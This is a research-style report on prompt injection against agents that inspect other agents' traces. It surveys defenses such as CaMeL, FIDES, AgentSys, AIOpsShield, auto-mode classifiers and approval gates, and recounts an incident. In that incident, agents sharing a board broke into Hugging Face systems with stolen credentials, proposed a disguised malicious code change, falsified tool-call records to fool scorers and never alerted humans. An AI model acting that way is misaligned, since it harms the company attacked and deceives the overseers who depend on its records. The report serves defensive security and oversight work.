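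Persuasion did not always succeed. Agent 49903 proposed another risky experiment, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. When its own run was about to end, 49903 decided the risk to its task was too high and withdrew. Caution could also spread through the board. After one volunteer attempted a dangerous test and never reported back, others warned everyone within ten minutes not to repeat it.

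### Refusals and objections

Agents often recognized that they were exceeding their task, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to use a credential that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but continued with the rest of the attack.

The clearest objection came when an agent asked the board to consent to or veto its plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The objector used the name 38148C, as did the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack. If they were the same agent, it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

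No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

The investigators may have missed other refusals, because AI models searched the transcripts for them and one of the checks on ethical reasoning covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents joined, so at most 53 stayed out for any reason.

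### What a shared board can show about reading

Every agent on the board could write to it as well as read it, so the incident does not isolate the effect of read-only access. KAM1196A gave in after another agent replied to its attempt to delay, but agent B cannot get a reply to its doubts from a finished trace. The agents also wanted what the board offered, while B gains nothing from A's projects succeeding. The file that PHASEONE10841 left for its successor is better evidence about diagnosis, but it is one handover between two agents that wanted to cheat on the same task.

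Because agents wrote to a shared board, it was also hard to know who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature shows only who wrote a claim, so signing the false claim about the scorer would not have made it true.

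The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later version of the test, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The incident showed that capable agents can lead one another into serious harm through text alone, with no attacker involved. It cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the 1,200 agents shared one board and mostly one model, and so amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent observations. For that reason, RogueHandoff-20, the benchmark Wu and colleagues built after the incident, tests single handoffs under controlled conditions.

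### AI models as readers in the investigation

In the investigation, AI agents read other agents' state to find out what had gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident also ran on Sol, so the model was sometimes used to analyze its own behavior.

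These readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reader's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Like the attackers, the second reader had treated approval on the attackers' own board as permission.

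This is the incident's most direct evidence that a trace can mislead an agent that is diagnosing a failure, but the cause is unclear. Sol may have adopted the attackers' view from the transcripts, or it may be too charitable in any similar review. The investigators did not compare Sol with an unrelated model on the same transcripts. They report that changing the instructions helped somewhat.

Other errors had nothing to do with influence. One reader overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected any. They also worried that reading about collusion might make the readers more likely to collude. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but nobody could have read so much material in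 the time available.

The investigators checked passages by hand where they could, but short passages made little sense without context, so they still relied heavily on the readers. Comparing separate records worked better. A reader searched the transcripts to find who had written each of 100 random messages from a copy of the board. It found the exact action that had posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more. The investigators concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, although the sample is compatible with a figure as low as 94.6 percent.

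An earlier version of this test had suggested that the first 285 or so transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. In response, OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30 percent, and supplied a much more complete set of transcripts.

Hugging Face also used AI readers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes analysis agents that went through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, as The Stack reports. It switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without those filters.

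### Falsified records

In the more complete set of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had learned to falsify their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, contained falsified tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused instead appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST" and finished at once. All the cases they found were small tests that a careful reader could recognize. The agents wanted to fool an imagined scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people.

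In Khalifa and colleagues' rewriting experiment, a judge could find the truth by relying on the recorded actions and screenshots. In the 2026 incident, some of the recorded results were false, but agents planned the falsifications openly in their reasoning and expressed excitement when they worked. A judge that ignored the reasoning would have missed some of the clearest evidence. The investigators suggest that agents may have learned in training that scorers do not look at their reasoning, in which case this openness could disappear if scorers started looking.

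The AI readers missed the falsifications entirely in an early search for deception, and a later search designed to find them overlooked the ones in PHASEONE10841's transcript. The true share is therefore probably above 7 percent. A sufficiently skilled falsification might leave no trace, although the investigators would then have expected to see some half-successful attempts too.

The two reports seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they do not address the difference.

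Agents also tried to change earlier entries in their transcripts, but the investigators found no case where this had worked by 13 July. After that date, agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board before OpenAI copied it, but cannot rule it out.

In the refund case, agent B could normally check agent A's version of events against the payment service's reply in A's trace. If A could falsify that reply, the trace might be consistent but wrong, so B would need the payment service's own log, stored where A cannot change it.

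## Designs that limit what the inspecting agent is shown

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep their history in a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends giving write access only to the program that runs the agent and using append-only storage, where software can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones.

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable instead of preventing them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists hash chaining as a common method. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data, and each log entry eᵢ gets one that also covers the fingerprint before it:

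hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If A alters the third entry, h₃ and every later fingerprint will no longer match. An agent that could rewrite the whole file could also recalculate the chain, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint out of the agent's reach.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) combines append-only storage with isolation. Agents can send events to the log but cannot read or change its contents, so they could not use it to pass messages to each other either.

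An intact log can still contain false statements. It would preserve the customer's theory about the duplicate check word for word, along with any tool result that A falsified before the log received it. Fuller logs also give B more text that could mislead it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. That record would help B find a cause, but A would have written much of it after reading the customer's message.

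### Replacing an outsider's words

AIOpsShield, the defense that Pasquini and colleagues built after their log experiments, removes outsiders' text from the log before the agent reads it. It finds which parts of the log outsiders can fill by running a harmless version of the attack before the agent goes into service.

The software first looks for places where the application accepts input, and engineers can add any it missed. It then sends requests with the marker CANARY in every field a visitor controls. To find where outsiders can write, it searches all the telemetry for that marker, including copies with different capitalization or in a common encoding.

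A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry that contained the marker. The template is a search pattern that recognizes the entry and splits it into named parts, such as the time, the error code and the username. The software labels the parts that held the marker as untrusted. Because an attacker's text may not look like a single word, the software also generates five versions of the entry with random characters and requires the template to match them all.

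Once the agent is in service, AIOpsShield compares each log entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted parts. This is an excerpt from a failed login, where the attacker had entered a false explanation as the username:

| | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Before | `User: [SOLUTION] 404s are caused by the nginx ... is not registered` |
| After | `User: User#12 is not registered` |

The attacker had put a claim in the log's field for the referring page, and the system replaced it with the label "Referrer_url#16". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether forty errors came from one user or from forty. Engineers can still read the original log.

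The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. None of the repeated attacks succeeded, but the attack and the defense used the same software to find the fields an outsider can fill, so the attack was unlikely to use a field the defense had overlooked. An attacker with a better search might find one, though Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely if the setup is thorough, because defenders can read the application's source code and attackers usually can't.

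The method depends on three conditions:

- The application produces a fixed set of log entries that the operator can list in advance.
- The entries have a regular structure, so software can separate a visitor's words from the rest.
- The visitor's words contribute little to finding the fault.

To check the third condition, Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks with real faults and no attack, and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. This evidence is limited because the tasks covered only two faults, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on what a visitor types. If an apostrophe in a customer's name crashed an order form, replacing the name with a label such as "User#12" would hide the cause. The agent also failed every run of the three tasks labeled "analysis", with or without AIOpsShield.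 Judging by the label, these were the tasks that asked for the cause, so the test could not show whether the defense makes diagnosis harder.

### When the evidence is prose

An agent's trace only partly meets these conditions. The program that runs A stores each message, tool call and result separately, so the shop knows which field holds the customer's message. The shop could also replace the customer's words in the payment service's log.

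A's reasoning is harder to clean because it has no fixed structure, and a marker would miss any of the customer's ideas that A has restated.

The third condition fails completely in the refund case. If B sees only "Customer_message#1" in place of the complaint, it cannot tell that A requested a refund for an order without a lamp. The shop could check the product name against its catalog and pass on only that name, but something would first have to extract it from the message. A quarantined reader, a model that has no tools and can return only restricted output, could do this.

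A's reasoning can also be important evidence. In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces a harmful action back to where an injection entered the run. It uses the agent's reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It then compares the calls with what the user had authorized and follows the unauthorized ones back to their source, such as a web page.

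The researchers mixed 600 attacks into the records of 1,800 ordinary requests, and AgentTracer found the exact entry point in 94 percent of the attacks. In a separate test of 100 attacks, they replaced the links drawn from reasoning with the order of the calls. Accuracy fell from 91 to 74 percent, and the share of attack steps that AgentTracer recovered fell from 90 to 59 percent.

Organizing the record also helped. In another test of 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point 94 percent of the time, while two general-purpose agents using the same language model to read the raw logs found it 70 and 69 percent of the time.

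These results don't show that AgentTracer resists manipulation. It uses a language model to read contaminated logs, but the planted texts targeted the original agents, not the investigator. Yao and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot modify the logs. They exclude attacks that never lead to a tool call, so a false explanation that changes only B's report would be outside the system's scope.

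### Withholding the agent's own account

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether actions such as shell commands may run without the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.

If the classifier does not see the agent's explanations, the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already approved an action. Removing tool results keeps out most text written by outsiders. The classifier rarely needs either the explanations or the tool results. If a file instructs the agent to send the user's passwords to a website and the agent tries to, the classifier can tell that the user never asked for this, even though it has not seen the file.

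Withholding tool results can remove evidence that the classifier needs. For example, when the agent tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also saw the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had clearly asked for. The table shows the error rates of the version Anthropic released.

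| Test | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff use | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The second row covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be between about 8 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, a mistake that hiding the agent's arguments did not prevent.

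Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this was the main change after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Software can collect facts about the surroundings directly, so the classifier gains context without relying on the agent's account. B could benefit similarly if the shop's own software supplied the order history.

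In another test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded with the safeguards off, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside researcher claims to have got past auto mode in 80 percent of attempts.

Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes two further measures that bear on inspection. By default, the classifier lets the agent read the transcripts of its sessions but blocks it from writing to them. When a helper agent finishes a task, the classifier reviews the helper's work and report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier flags a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning at the top.

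B would need more information than the classifier, which only answers yes or no about one action, because B has to explain a failure. Without the payment service's replies, B would see five refund requests and no reason for the repetition. But those replies contain the customer's words, so B would be exposed to the customer's text even if it never saw A's reasoning. B would also still see some of A's claims, because saving the note about an outage and writing to the customer are actions.

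If B reads only the customer's message, A's actions and their results, it could still find the wrong order number but might not learn why A chose that order. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints. In 55.4 percent of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, its final answer did not mention it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run text repeatedly through the same layers, and found that monitors did much worse without the reasoning. Both studies compared reasoning with written answers, but a record of tool calls and results might reveal more than a written answer.

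An operator could have B write a first diagnosis from A's actions and results, then show it A's reasoning and ask for a second. An engineer could then check any conclusion that changed. None of these studies tested this approach.

### Fixed rules that decide what a model reads

An operator can also limit how much of an agent's log a model reads. Zhang and colleagues placed a gate of fixed rules between the log and the model that audits it. Some rules match a single action, such as a command that fits a pattern. Others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending a message outside. When a rule matches, the auditing model reads the recent part of the log and judges the action before it runs. Text in the log cannot change the rules, but an attacker can phrase an action so that no rule matches it.

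A language model wrote the rules in advance by studying runs whose outcomes were known. In each round, it proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor, and the researchers' system kept them only if they raised the score

J = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × C / C₀,

where C is the average number of tokens the auditor used per run and C₀ is the number it used with the starting rules. Zhang and colleagues then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, of which 81 were harmful.

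| Method | Harmful runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate with starting rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate with improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved gate cut token use by 69 percent and halved the false alarms, but it missed more harmful runs. The reduction in false alarms may not hold for other runs, since the false alarm rate was 24 percent on another set.

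The detection rates also need correcting, because the researchers counted a detection each time the auditing model's provider refused to process a trace for its harmful content. With the improved gate, 14 of the 59 detections depended on a refusal. If refusals were not counted as detections, the rate could be as low as 55.6 percent with the improved gate and 64.2 percent with full auditing.

Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the improved gate missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the action that revealed the harm. Two of those actions were clicks that the log recorded only by the number of the button or link, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked.

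Diagnosis has a similar problem. A rule that selects repeated requests would include A's four retries but omit the step where A chose the wrong order, because that step looked routine. B would then see only the consequences of the mistake. Fixed rules are therefore probably better for choosing which runs B should examine than which steps of a run it may see.

The gate also does little to protect the auditor once it starts reading. Zhang and colleagues shorten ordinary tool output but keep the agent's reasoning and other agents' messages in full because they may contain evidence of harm, whereas Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning because it may be persuasive. Zhang and colleagues did not test reasoning that an attacker wrote to deceive the auditor, and they leave attackers who know about the monitor to future work.

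### Labels and detectors

A simpler approach leaves the text in place and either marks it as untrusted or runs a detector over it. Labels have the same limits as the warnings given to judges, which helped some models much more than others. Detectors missed most or all of the false explanations in the log experiments.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defense can defeat most defenses of this kind. Newer studies have found similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that software revised after observing the results. On a small Qwen model, the strongest attack's average success rate across defenses rose from 21.7 percent for fixed attacks to 41.8 percent for revised ones. The rate was up to 50 percent against some of the defenses that had looked best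 against fixed attacks.

Detectors can also fail when no attacker is adapting to them. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out that they often perform worse on kinds of text absent from their training data.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was ordinary code that checked the model's answers before the user received them, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. That code could search for known pieces of text because the study tested whether models would reveal secrets. Code checking a diagnosis would have no comparable text to search for.

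## Designs that limit what the inspecting agent can do

Filters and labels will sometimes fail, and agent B will then believe or obey planted text. Several designs limit the consequences of these failures. Most separate the model that reads untrusted text from the model or program that decides what to do next.

### Separating the reader from the planner

Simon Willison proposed an early version in April 2023, as he recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). It uses two models, a planner and a quarantined reader. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools. The reader handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. The planner never sees what the reader wrote. It refers to each result by a name, such as "$email-summary-1", and can tell the surrounding program to show that item to the user. An instruction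 hidden in an email therefore reaches only the reader, which has no tools to carry it out.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined reader extracts the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker without departing from the plan.

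Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The planner sees only the request. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder.
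2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined reader, which must answer in a set format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address inherits the email's label because it came from the email.
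5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written in code. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

The email can change the address, but it cannot add a step, because the planner finished the program before any model read the email.

With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o mini, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30 percent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 64 percent for an agent without defenses, and used about seven times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar run, in which CaMeL again stopped every attack and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. The paper's own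 system completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

These reruns may overstate the loss. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the original studies of CaMeL and a similar system found a loss of up to 30 percent, less than Wen and colleagues measured. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, and writing a complete program in advance is probably harder for it than working one step at a time.

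### Trust labels in FIDES

FIDES, the similar system, lets the planner look at some results as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it at Microsoft. Every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

The planner's context also has a label. As in Biba's low-water mark policy, this label drops to untrusted as soon as the planner reads untrusted text, after which the planner may not take consequential actions. To delay this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

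If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can open it and accept the lower label, or it can ask a quarantined reader for a restricted answer. FIDES ranks the possible types of answer by how much information they can hold:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A yes/no answer holds one bit, so a policy might let the planner act on a yes or no that came from an untrusted email, but not on a sentence from it. For example, the reader could return yes if an email asks for a meeting. A second query could then extract the date and names into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

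Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
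| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84 percent without checks to 42 percent with them. FIDES recovered 8 percentage points of that loss. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same checks rose to 16 points.

The finding that no attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks depends on what counts as success. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes, which the researchers discounted after reviewing each case. Across their tests, the discounted cases included attacks that changed the text of an answer without changing which tools the agent used. Discounting such attacks is reasonable for an agent that sends money, but an attacker who wants agent B to report a false cause only needs to change the text of its answer.

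The benchmark runs also left out the restricted answer types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The figures therefore don't measure the part of FIDES that would be most useful in diagnosis.

### Isolated workers in AgentSys

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, also works without a complete plan. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A new worker agent then reads the tool's output and fills in those fields. The worker does not receive the user's request or the main agent's history, and the system discards the worker's context when it finishes.

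A worker can call further tools, but a validator must approve any call with side effects. The validator is a model that sees the user's request and a list of the calls so far, but never the raw output. If it refuses a call, another model strips the output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

These designs mainly aim to keep planted text from staying in the inspecting agent's context. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, an injection in the first result succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. This puts B, the inspecting agent, at risk because it starts its investigation with the customer's complaint, which could contain an injection.

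With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7 to 0.8 percent. It completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent (64.4 compared with 63.5 percent) but used about four times as many tokens. Isolation alone, without the validator and the cleaning step, reduced attack success to 2.2 percent, but the agent then completed only 56 percent of tasks. Attacks that software repeatedly revised against the full system succeeded 2.1 percent of the time overall and 6.9 percent of the time in banking.

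The check on the returned fields is loose, because the main agent accepts any answer in valid JSON, a standard data format, even if the fields differ from the ones it requested. A text field can also hold any text, so a "name" could include an instruction, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If B's worker returned a text field called "cause", the customer's theory about the duplicate check could pass through it unchanged.

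### Why a diagnosis does not fit a fixed plan

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would be right whatever the data turn out to be. If D is the set of possible situations and S(d) is the set of correct solutions in situation d, the condition is

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

Diagnosis fails this condition because the correct report depends on the data. B should attribute the failure to agent A if A chose the wrong order, but to the payment service if the service was down. B therefore has to learn something from the data before it can finish, and usually before it can choose its next query. In AgentDojo's four settings, between 5 and 44 percent of tasks depended on the data in this way, so the benchmark's completion rates probably make these designs look better suited to diagnosis than they are.

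A plan can contain branches, however. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, and a quarantined model identifies which situation has occurred. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before every step.

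B's planner could prepare branches for a wrong order number, an outage or an expired card, but not for a fault that nobody has seen before. Much of the field imposes this limit deliberately. A 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere collected designs that resist prompt injection, and Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes its explanation that they work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Investigating an unfamiliar failure is close to an arbitrary task, so these designs tend to restrict it too.

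An attacker can also exploit branches by supplying false facts that lead the agent into an approved one, without adding any instruction. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 101 such tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent of the time against one with a separate planner and quarantined reader.

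Zingrillo and colleagues' own defense, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. It stopped every attack and completed 97 percent as many ordinary tasks as the plain two-model design. But the benchmark counted an attack as successful only if a harmful action broke one of those limits, so it would not count a false fact that led an agent into the wrong branch without breaking a limit. If the customer's message led B into a branch for a faulty duplicate check, COBRA could stop B from switching the check off, but B would still report the check as the cause.

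Restricted answers have the same weakness. Suppose B's quarantined reader has to pick the cause from four options: configuration, software bug, outage or wrong input. Its answer leaves almost no room for a command but can still be wrong. The planted explanations in Pasquini and colleagues' log experiments would easily fit the "configuration" option, and a model misled by one would presumably pick it. False claims of authority also misled the model that Pandey and Bhujang tested, even though it was restricted to fixed answers.

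It is safer to ask the reader for facts the shop can check. If B asks which of the customer's purchases the complaint mentions, the shop can compare the answer with its order history, but it has no such check for an answer about what caused the failure.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is a simpler guide for operators. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

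- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers making changes. This matters for B because switching off the duplicate check would harm the shop even if no data were sent out.

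An inspecting agent nearly always has the first property, because traces contain outsiders' words. It usually has the second as well, since B reads customers' messages and payment records. Under the rule, the shop should therefore withhold the third, which is a reason to make B's access read-only. The shop also has to prevent B from regaining the third property in less obvious ways, such as by repeating A's refund request, posting its report on a public page or writing to a memory that other agents use.

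Because the rule applies to one session at a time, an operator can appear to satisfy it and still be exposed. If B passes its report to a repair agent in a new session, B has only the first two properties. The repair agent appears to have only the last two, because its input comes from another agent. But the report may repeat the customer's claims, so the repair agent is also processing untrusted input and has all three. Tenet's attack through Sentry's own agent worked this way. To apply the rule correctly, the shop would have to treat B's report as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text B read.

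### Proposal and approval

In the designs so far, a false diagnosis still does damage if somebody acts on it. An operator can therefore let B propose a repair and have someone else decide whether to make it.

Software can make sure that nobody skips this step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check to CaMeL that examines the whole plan before any of it runs. One of their examples comes from a security team that requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. Written as a formula, the rule is

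AG(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host)),

where AG means "in every state on every possible path". A program called a model checker goes through all the paths in the plan. If one of them isolates a computer without approval, the checker rejects the plan and returns that path, so that the planner can add the missing step. CaMeL alone would discover the problem only when it reached the isolation step, possibly after a long and costly analysis. The shop could write a similar rule for changes to its refund code.

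*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that several features of Python make guarantees of this kind difficult. CaMeLoT avoids some of these features by accepting only simple programs, but its conservative handling of loops may cause it to reject safe plans. Even a perfect check would show only that the plan includes a request for approval, not that the approver looked carefully.

People review actions less carefully when they have to approve them often. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed to complete AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 in total, while FIDES, which asked only when an action broke a policy, needed about 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It completed 59 percent of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50 percent for FIDES and 24 percent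 for the agent that asked before every consequential action.

Those figures rest on the assumption that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, which Kolluri and colleagues did not test with people. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email when tired from jet lag.

The assumption is especially doubtful for a poisoned diagnosis. An engineer who receives a request to send customer records to an unknown address can see that something is wrong. A diagnosis that cites real log entries for a false cause has no such obvious sign, and the engineer would have to repeat much of the investigation to find the mistake.

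Engineers could judge approval requests better if the requests showed the trust labels and origin of the data, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest. In the refund case, the request could show that the only source for the faulty-check theory is the customer who wants the refund, which an engineer could assess in seconds.

Prudentia can also prompt a person to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be risky here, because if an engineer endorsed A's trace, the customer's words in it would count as trusted for the rest of the investigation, before anyone knew what had gone wrong. B proposes few changes, so approving them one at a time takes little effort.

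The shop could also test a repair on a copy of its system before anyone approves it. Retrying A's failed refund would not expose the attacker's repair, because the refund goes through once the duplicate check is switched off. The test would also have to request a second refund for the same order and confirm that the system still rejects it.

### Separate networks and storage

These limits do little if the agents can exchange text by another route, as some could in the 14 setups that Wu and colleagues audited. In mini-SWE-agent, the coding setup that shared a network by default, each agent runs in a container, a lightweight isolated environment. Wu and colleagues created three random markers in one container and read all of them from another. When they turned off the receiving container's network, the read failed, although the container could still run its own programs.

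Other setups prevented agents from reading across sessions. Harbor gives each session its own network, and a similar attempt there timed out. Inspect turns the network off in the configurations it generates.

Shared storage can connect agents too. One scoring program saved each attempt's results under a different file name but in the same workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some web-browsing tests give agents separate browsers but the same accounts on the same sites, which might let one agent leave text for another. Stored text can also reach a run that starts after the run that wrote it has ended.

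Wu and colleagues showed that a route existed, but they didn't test whether an agent would find it, because they used no AI models and gave the receiving container the other's address. OpenAI's agents did find ways to exchange messages in 2026, so operators shouldn't assume that agents will miss an open route. The marker test takes few enough resources that any operator can repeat it. It should include runs done one after the other, because an inspecting agent usually starts after the inspected agent has finished.

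An agent can work without network access even if its model runs elsewhere. In RogueHandoff-20, the agents' containers had no outside connection, and a small program on the host computer passed their requests to the model.

### A design for agent B

The shop could combine these ideas to let B investigate the failed refund. The table lists the parts of such a design.

| Component | Influence it blocks | What remains |
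|---|---|---|
| Copies of A's trace and of the payment service's own log, in storage A cannot change | Later changes to the record, and replies that A invented | Statements that were false from the start |
| A container for B with no network, an empty working folder and read-only access to those copies | Messages from other runs, and rules in A's memory files that B might load as its own | Everything in the copies |
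| A quarantined reader that starts afresh for each document and chooses its answers from fixed lists | Open instructions to B, and nearly all of any hidden code | A wrong choice from the list |
| A planner that sees only those answers and the shop's database, and chooses among approved read-only queries | Customers' and A's prose steering the investigation directly | Wrong answers that lead it into the wrong branch |
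| A program that writes the report, gives the origin of each finding and marks it as confirmed only if the shop's or payment service's own records support it | The customer's theory or A's belief in an outage passing as fact | Causes that leave no such record |
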